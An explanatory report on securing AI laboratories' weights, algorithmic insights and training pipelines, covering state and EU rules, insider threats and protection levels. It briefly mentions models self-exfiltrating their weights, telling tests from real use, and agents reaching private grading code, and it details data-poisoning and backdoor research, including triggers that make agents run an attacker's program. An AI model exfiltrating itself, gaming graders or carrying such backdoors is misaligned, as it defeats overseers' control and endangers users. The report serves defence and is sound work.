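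The EU code's section on insider threats also includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", meaning that a model might copy its own weights out of the laboratory or damage other work. The code's remedies are to run models in isolated environments and to check training data for tampering. An assessor who accepts this threat has to treat the model's own permissions as a possible route to its weights.

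### Rules that single out weights

Two American states and the EU name model weights in their rules for AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

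The act defines "deploy" and "model weight" but not "unreleased". The word could mean any weights the public cannot download, or only those of a model customers cannot use yet. The first reading is more sensible, since stealing the weights of a deployed model can still do great harm. It also matches the EU code, under which protection continues until the parameters are public.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same words as California's law about unreleased weights, but it asks a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject, rather than how it "approaches" it. Neither state sets a minimum level of security. The Act's current text comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

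Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. Their shared definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not in itself be a critical safety incident in either state.

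This is a strange gap in rules that single out weights. The broader definition that New York's legislators originally passed, also on the New York State Senate website, counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test was closer to sensitivity because it was based on what a theft made possible. Injuries may come years after a theft, and investigators may never be able to trace them to it.

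The EU code gives the most detail on security. Its signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure", and the appendix calls for "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures compare with relevant standards, and the code gives RAND's report on weights as an example.

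Each signatory chooses the attackers it intends to withstand, but the list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The code does not name hostile states, so a company's protection against them depends on whether it expects them to attack. However, the code requires the company to consider how capable its models are and will become.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any of the six companies in the American advisory is on the list.

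### What developers promise

Developers were promising to protect model weights before these rules existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that in every policy it studied, the developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, and tests its models for them. The developer also commits to protecting a model's weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as the model approaches one of these capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

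These policies rank weights by what the model can do, which is close to ranking them by sensitivity. They also depend heavily on the tests, because the weights stay at the lower level of protection if a test misses a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a promise works and how it can change. In a 2025 report on its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, Anthropic described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The ASL-3 standards had two aims, to protect weights from theft and to make the models harder to misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares developers' commitments with the EU code, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deployed under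 ASL-3. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a statement reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). A laboratory's older promises are therefore an unreliable guide to what it would do now if its security fell short.

California and New York require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and New York can fine violators up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and can weaken them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can also redact details whose disclosure would endanger their security, which is reasonable but makes the remaining text harder to judge.

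The fines are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that IAPS says go into a leading model. IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. It judged that AI data centres were not on course to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

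## Algorithmic insights, code and research results

Stolen weights give a thief one model, which loses value as newer ones appear, but knowing how a laboratory builds its models could help the thief train all its later models. RAND covered this knowledge separately in a report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July 2026.

They define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers the idea and the code that implements it. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes anything already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

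Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three categories and illustrate them with techniques that are now public. Training insights change what a model learns from or how it learns. They include the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and methods for cleaning large datasets. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use, for example by having a small model draft an answer for a large one to check.

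### A sentence and a codebase

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and how much of it outsiders can observe. Its value to a thief depends on how well it works on other models and hardware (its transferability) and how long it stays useful before somebody improves on it or discovers it independently (its shelf life).

The table shows these properties for two very different examples. One is the rule that, for a fixed amount of computing power, it is often better to train a smaller model on more data. Researchers published this rule in 2022, but the table describes it as if it were still secret. The other is an imagined laboratory's complete training code, which runs to tens of thousands of lines.

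| Property | Rule about model size and data | Complete training code |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence, which anyone can remember | Too long to memorise |
| Access | Everyone who plans a training run or approves its budget | Many engineers, though few need all of it |
| Medium | Memories, slides, planning documents, chat messages | Repositories, settings files, engineers' laptops |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it if the company discloses the size of its models and datasets | Almost none |
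| Transferability | High, since it applies to many language models | Lower, since much of the code suits one laboratory's machines |
| Shelf life | Until a rival runs similar experiments | Falls as the hardware and models change |

An algorithmic insight is easier to steal than the code that implements it, and could well be worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

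Size also protects the code less than the table might suggest. 50,000 lines are too many to memorise, but at 40 characters a line they come to only 2 megabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry in 16 seconds. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months would therefore hardly delay the theft of the code.

The same insight can also exist in several forms. A training recipe might be in a repository, an internal document and its developers' memories, so securing the repository leaves two other ways to get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore do not prescribe a set of protections for each type of insight.

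### What an insight is worth to a thief

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in some ways more valuable than any single model, because a thief can apply them to successive generations of models. In their example, an adversary who obtained RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained much more usable.

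A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to follow it, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. But many post-training and inference insights take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them to improve a model that anyone can download.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to better algorithms. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, so it was not short of equipment.

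DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also excluded the cost of its earlier research and experiments. The results of such experiments can be sensitive even when they are disappointing. If a laboratory tests 20 ideas at $2 million each and only one works, a rival considering the same ideas would save $38 million by learning which one worked. It would save just as much by obtaining a list of the 19 failures, which the laboratory might not think to protect.

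### Estimating the head start

An assessor can roughly convert an insight's effect on efficiency into months of progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, thanks to better algorithms. If an insight lets a developer reach the same performance with m times less computing power, then:

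head start in months = 8 × log₂(m)

An insight that halves the computing power needed (m = 2) gives a head start of eight months, the time one halving takes. An insight that cuts it by a factor of 1.5 (m = 1.5) gives about 4.7 months.

The eight-month figure is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, so it is dated. The table shows how the result changes if algorithms now improve faster or more slowly.

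| Efficiency gain (m) | Halving every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 7.0 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |

Faster progress makes each insight worth fewer months, because rivals would reach the same efficiency sooner on their own. An assessor can still use the formula to rank the insights, because their order is the same at either rate.

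The formula assumes that a rival can catch up only by improving its algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has also grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this gives a fifteenfold annual increase. A rival that could keep up with both trends would make up a factor of 1.5 in about 1.8 months, while one that cannot buy more chips would need 4.7 months. The insight is therefore most valuable to someone who has enough chips to use it but cannot easily get more, which may describe a state under export controls.

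Adding up several insights can also be misleading. Two insights that each have an m of 1.5 are together worth 9.4 months if their effects are independent, but less if both remove the same inefficiency.

The head start measures how far ahead an insight puts a thief, but not how long the advantage lasts. An assessor can estimate the insight's value in money by converting m into the monthly benefit h and using the earlier formula, h × T. For example, if a rival spends $100 million a month on training and m is 1.5, it would get $150 million worth of training each month, so h would be $50 million.

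### How insights leak through people

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were consistently most concerned about human intelligence, meaning attempts to get information from or through people. They worried especially about employees who unknowingly reveal too much in casual conversations, conference talks or social settings. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

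The study added six attack routes to RAND's earlier list, which covered model weights. Five are former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, surveillance from inside a building, and surveillance from outside it. These matter much less for weights because a terabyte of data is too much to overhear or read off a screen. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

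Experts thought even amateurs could exploit some routes, such as former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The ratings are judgements rather than counts of actual leaks, but there are real cases. In 2025, the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Chinese national of uploading technical secrets from the major American technology company where he worked and leaving to start his own.

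A departing employee may also reveal an insight from memory, which a laboratory can't prevent by recovering their laptop and closing their accounts. Confidentiality agreements and exit interviews help by making clear what the person must not share.

A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal part of it to an employee who has no permission to see it. Researchers showed in 2025 that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat could expose code from private repositories. An assessor should therefore rate an assistant's access as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive repository it can read.

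### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the attacker classes OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. It also includes the measures of RAND's matching level for weights, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind the model.

The levels differ mainly in how strictly they divide insights into compartments, which are groups of information that each have their own list of people allowed to see them. In the report's example, one team at an imagined company has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

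| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder gains by compromising her account or team |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in an internal repository | Insights from every team |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | Someone authorised to see the recipe writes a summary that omits its techniques, and software logs the transfer | Much the same, but unusual requests to other compartments raise an alert |
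| ISL4 | Two people approve a summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | Nothing from the recipe's compartment beyond the summary, even with full control of her team's servers, because each compartment has its own encryption keys |
| ISL5 | Staff carry an approved summary between separate secure sites | No network route to the recipe, so the intruder needs a separate operation against its compartment |

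ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet them. ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do. The two highest levels would restrict travel and working from home, and ISL5 might require some staff to live on site. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a laboratory that expects to need them has to start early.

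Brass-Gershovich and colleagues prefer dividing information into compartments to protecting a short list of the most valuable items. A list suits model weights, which are files in known places, but a laboratory's most important insight may be in a chat message whose value nobody has recognised yet. A compartment protects everything inside it, including results nobody would have listed, and limits how much a thief gets from one compromised person or account. A laboratory can still rank its compartments and apply the strictest rules to those whose insights transfer most widely or stay useful longest.

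### The AI 2027 forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop over the following few years, had earlier defined separate security levels for weights and for "algorithmic secrets". A laboratory meets a given level for secrets if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

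Dean's definition describes a result, whereas RAND's levels describe the measures that should achieve it. Dean's is easier to test in principle, but a laboratory would first have to decide which 10 kilobytes mattered most.

Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the difference about a millionfold, but his figures give a ratio of two billion. He also estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce some from memory. In his scenario, the leading US project reaches level 5 for weights in late 2027 but for secrets only in 2028, after limiting access to about 100 people.

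The forecast gives a reason to expect insights to stay more vulnerable than weights, but it doesn't show that they are more sensitive. Its dates also depend on the rest of the scenario, including a Chinese theft of US weights in early 2027 that leads the government to intervene.

Dean's numbers can also be used to estimate how much compartments limit leaks. He assumes that about 0.5 per cent of employees with access are passing secrets to a rival, a rate he bases loosely on spies in the Manhattan Project. If 1,000 people can see everything, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is a spy and the rival gets everything. If the same people and insights are divided into ten compartments of 100 people each, each compartment has a 39 per cent chance of containing a spy. On average about four of the ten leak, and the chance that all ten leak is about 1 in 11,000.

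That calculation assumes that spies are spread at random and that nobody sees more than one compartment. A capable intelligence service would try to recruit the research leaders who see several. Compartments work best when very few people have access to several, but that is hard to arrange in AI research because new work often combines ideas from different areas.

### Reasons to keep fewer secrets

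Rivals often discover the same things independently. The more laboratories work on a problem, the sooner one of them is likely to repeat a discovery, and the less valuable it is to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, though they think others could remain unique for years. A laboratory rarely knows in advance which kind it has. It can check how long its past discoveries took to appear elsewhere, although this would miss rivals who made the same discovery and kept it secret.

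Another reason to limit secrecy around algorithmic insights is that AI researchers have traditionally shared their methods, which lets others check and improve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should publish, and call the wider question highly contested.

Some insights may do more good than harm in a rival's hands. RLHF, for example, makes models more useful and better at following people's wishes. If a stolen technique made a rival's models less dangerous, L(K with x) could be lower than L(K), and the insight's sensitivity would be negative for a government concerned about accidents. A company concerned about its market share might still rate the same technique as highly sensitive.

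Secrecy also slows research. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity and hinder collaboration, but they disagreed sharply about whether the protection was worth these losses.

The head-start formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose that strict compartments slow a laboratory's research by 20 per cent, or 2.4 months of progress a year, and that without them a rival has a 30 per cent chance each year of stealing an insight worth 4.7 months. Preventing that theft saves an average of 1.4 months of the laboratory's lead a year, which is less than the 2.4 months lost. But if the thief would otherwise get a full year's insights, worth 12 months, the compartments save an average of 3.6 months and are worthwhile.

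This comparison counts only the laboratory's lead over its rival. An insight that made it much easier to build a weapon could justify strict secrecy even if it saved the rival no time.

### Dangerous results found by models

A laboratory's models can now produce research results that are dangerous in themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

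The companies reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They are also withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

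A weakness in cryptography doesn't help anyone build better AI, so it isn't an algorithmic insight and would fail the progress test in Section 6601. It could pass the compromise test, since AI companies also rely on encryption. Most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would underestimate how sensitive the result is.

As with a training recipe, the thief may need a lot of computing power to use what they steal. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and build on it. A leading state is therefore a more serious threat here than a criminal group with a few servers.

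Defenders can reduce the value of this kind of secret by replacing the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do this in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Once everyone has switched, the weaknesses will matter mainly for encrypted messages recorded before the switch.

Other researchers may find the weaknesses before then. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones, but two teams reaching similar results within months suggests that a third could too. The companies also alerted others that there were weaknesses to find when they made their announcement, but they had a good reason to make it, because organisations are more likely to replace their cryptography quickly if they know why.

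Accounts differ on how far the government wanted to slow this work. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed claims that it requested a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for more research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), and the two companies cite her view that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

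Restricting access to a written result achieves little if the model that produced it is easier to reach, since a thief could use the model to try to reproduce the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Test records may contain a dangerous result before any researcher has read them, so a laboratory that tests models on such subjects should put the records in a restricted compartment from the start and widen access only after someone has checked them.

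## Training data and the training pipeline

Anyone can download the training data, code and practice tasks that the K2 Team used, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. Secretly changing the team's own copies before its next training run could still do great harm, because the change would affect every model the team trained on them.

A change at this stage also spreads further than a change to a finished file, because it affects the checkpoints, the final weights, the quantised builds and any model later trained from them. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones wrote, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that a compromised model could pass on a hidden loyalty this way. They consider poisoned training data the main route to a compromised model. Crude edits to the weights are easier to catch because they suddenly raise prediction error, which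 engineers can see in their logs.

The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a file name. Ordinary tests therefore miss it, and engineers can't find it by reading the weights as they could read a program's code.

### Web text

Web text is the easiest part of the pipeline for an outsider to influence, since anyone can publish a page. There is also far too much of it to read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset that started with 245 billion raw pages and still had 97 billion after exact duplicates were removed. If 250 of the remaining pages were poisoned, an inspector who read 100,000 pages at random would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing at least one.

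Most planted text never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text in websites' public comment sections and estimated how much would end up in a training set. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the usual filters:

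0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Planted comments could therefore enter training through about 0.13 per cent of the pages in a web crawl. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a large public training set. Planting text in online adverts failed completely, because the text does not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

People have already tried to corrupt the training data of real systems. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines documents from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text meant for AI companies' crawlers. FineWeb, a widely used filtering pipeline, kept 27 of 158 documents. Of those 27, 23 (85 per cent) were defective, compared with 70 per cent before filtering. The sample is too small to show that the filter was more likely to keep defective text than sound text, but there is no sign that it was more likely to remove it. Banerjee and Aarne describe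 a 2025 case in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, after which users could get past the model's safeguards.

### The 250-document experiment

The best-known evidence on how much poisoned text an attack needs comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data, varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained each combination three times.

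The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could test for it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

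The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The table shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents were, assuming the standard 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
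| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, in which case an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would take about 5,400 on the largest. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

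These figures give a rough idea of how hard a repair would be. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly across a run of 450,000 steps, like the K2 Team's, one would appear every 1,800 steps and 100 would have appeared by step 180,000. To return to a point where the attack had probably not yet worked, engineers would have to go back to step 180,000 or earlier and repeat at least 60 per cent of the run.

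The experiment did not test whether the documents would get past a filter, because the researchers put them straight into the training data. The researchers also did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another planted behaviour, switching from English to German. Their largest model was about a thirtieth of the size of the K2 Team's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

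### Larger doses and post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a dangerous behaviour during pretraining and followed it through post-training. The models were meant to download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

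The behaviour survived, and when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the two smaller models. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent. On general capability tests after pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones at every size, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

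However, 0.1 per cent of the data was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment, which totalled 420,000 tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 500,000 tokens, the largest model showed the behaviour on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That was a single run with the weaker trigger, but it suggests that teaching a model a dangerous behaviour takes far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish. All three models were trained on the same amount of data, so the results don't show whether a larger dataset would require more poison.

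Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. They planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then trained them on clean instruction-following examples. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The two studies may differ because one planted a backdoor and the other a general preference. Clean post-training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct it, whereas a general preference can affect many ordinary answers, which such examples can correct. Neither team tested this explanation, or any model above 4 billion parameters.

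An assessor should therefore not assume that 250 documents are enough to compromise a leading model. The reasons to rate the pipeline's integrity as highly sensitive are how much harm successful tampering would do and how long it could go unnoticed.

### Filters

Filters remove poor or suspicious text before training. If a filter catches a fraction r of poisoned documents and n have to get through for the attack to work, the attacker has to plant:

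n / (1 − r)

Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to show why even a very good filter may not be enough. If the filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 250,000 of them for 250 to get through. Those documents would contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A filter can also reject clean data, and one that wrongly rejected one clean page in a thousand would discard about 97 million of the 97 billion pages in the Beam collection.

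Several teams found in 2026 that the subtlest data poisoning is very hard to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), standard checks caught some simpler poisoned datasets, but removing the examples that an AI reviewer flagged barely weakened a subtler attack, even when the reviewer knew what to look for. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. A reviewer who tested only the suspicious examples could therefore wrongly conclude that they were safe.

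*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who publish a test along with poisoned training data for improving scores on it. One existing filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples for one task and none for two others. The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones, so reversing the filter might catch more of them, at least until attackers adapted.

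Defenders can also examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a test in which they must find a poisoned model's trigger without seeing its training data, and reports that analysing the weights can substantially reduce false detections. This result is encouraging but still far from a reliable test for a leading model.

The filter is also a sensitive component. An intruder who weakened it could let in poisoned data from many sources, and one who only copied it could test poisoned text against it in private. Banerjee and Aarne suggest periodically feeding it known bad samples to check that it still works. This would reveal a broad weakening of the filter, but might miss a change that admits a single unusual pattern.

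### Licensed and contractor-made data

Developers get most of their post-training data from private sources, according to Banerjee and Aarne, so an attacker usually needs access to the developer or one of its suppliers. They suspect that companies check this data less carefully than web text because they trust where it came from. A contractor who wrote 500 of a laboratory's 50,000 worked examples would supply only 1 per cent, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The laboratory could look for unusual patterns by comparing the work of contractors who did the same tasks. Changes to a licensed archive are easier to detect if the publisher still has the original.

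Contractors also know a lot about their customers' plans. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a security breach in spring 2026, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed at the time.

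*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, investigated. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) describes at least seven lawsuits over the breach. The alleged leak included screenshots of contractors' computers, which could show the tasks they were working on. A supplier that serves several rival laboratories may be a more attractive target than any one of them, because a single breach could reveal part of each customer's methods.

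### Human ratings and graders

Someone who altered the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a model more flattering or bias it towards a product. Raters often disagree in good faith, which makes a few false ratings hard to spot. Reversing 1,000 of a laboratory's 100,000 comparisons would change only 1 per cent of the total, but if all 1,000 concerned a subject with 2,000 comparisons, half the ratings on that subject would be reversed. Measuring agreement between raters separately for each subject would make the change much easier to see. Ratings from users are more exposed to tampering, because anyone with an account may be able to submit them.

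In much of reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts in place of human raters. A single grader may score millions of attempts, so tampering with it could affect the model more than poisoning one web page among billions of documents. If someone altered a grader to reward code with a particular security flaw, the model would learn to write code with that flaw even if all its training data was clean.

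Engineers might notice a sudden rise in scores, but they could mistake a small one for progress. They would be more likely to find the change to the grader if people checked a random sample of successful attempts, or if a separately written grader scored them again. OpenAI disclosed that its agents reached private grading code in July 2026, which shows that graders belong on a list of sensitive components. Practice tasks belong there too, because a task with a planted flaw can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when the grader works correctly.

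### Training code and outside software

Someone who can edit the training code can do most of what they could by poisoning the data, and more directly. They could change the mixture of data, skip a filter, or introduce a small error that leaves the developer with a worse model after months of computing. Reviewers have a reasonable chance of noticing such changes, because they can read the code and see who changed each line.

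They are much less likely to read all the outside software the code relies on. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious package it depended on called torchtriton.

The Mercor breach began in a similar way. The security firm Halborn says attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. They then used it to get malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. That code stole credentials for Mercor's systems. Nolan attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP and reports that developers typically download the library millions of times a day.

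The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which summarises a TechRepublic article. At three million downloads a day, that would be enough time for about 83,000 downloads. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

LiteLLM's code is public and would not help a rival build a better model, so the library fails the progress test in Section 6601, but it clearly passes the compromise test. Trivy also passes the compromise test, though an assessor could easily overlook a security tool because its purpose is to protect other components. A laboratory that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the bad release, but the same delay would also postpone fixes for urgent flaws.

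### Build systems, signatures and checkpoints

A build system turns source code into the programs that run on the cluster, and a signing system marks files as approved. An intruder who controlled the build system could add something to those programs that reviewers would never see, because the source code would not change. An intruder with use of the signing system could make their own file look approved. Both systems are small and contain little about AI, but they affect everything that passes through them.

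Neither a valid signature nor a matching fingerprint shows that a file is safe. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM using a maintainer's stolen credentials, so checking that the files came from the official account would not have revealed the attack.

Signatures are more useful for checkpoints. An intruder could replace a saved checkpoint with a poisoned model trained elsewhere, and the rest of the run would build on it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development. This protects the stored files but not the weights in the accelerators' memory, which change at every training step and so have no approved version to compare against.

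Storing a full checkpoint at every step would fill this gap, but for the K2 Team's largest model it would take about 2.4 exabytes, or 110,000 times the size of the published training data. A laboratory could instead repeat parts of the run and check that it gets the same weights, if its software gives identical results each time. The K2 Team's run contains 1,800 intervals of 250 steps. Repeating 18 of them at random would add about 1 per cent to the computation, but if only one interval had been altered, the chance of including it would be only 1 per cent. The method works better when engineers already have a reason to suspect a particular part of the run.

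### Evaluation results

False evaluation results could lead a laboratory to approve a dangerous model or spend months on the wrong approach. They are easier to correct than errors in most other parts of the pipeline, because testers can rerun the tests on the stored checkpoint. The harm depends mainly on what the laboratory does before anyone finds the error.

If test questions leak into the training data, a model may score well because it was trained on the answers, and the laboratory could overestimate the model's abilities. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets.

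### What a leak would reveal

The ratings below are illustrative judgements, assuming that the pipeline is unpublished and the thief is a rival developer with enough chips to train its own models.

| Component | What the thief would learn | Sensitivity to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | Almost nothing it could not collect itself | Low |
| Licensed archives | Which sources the developer pays for, and their contents | Low to moderate |
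| Data mixture and filter settings | Which choices worked best in the developer's experiments | High |
| Contractor-made examples and rating instructions | Which abilities the developer is working on and what it considers a good answer | High |
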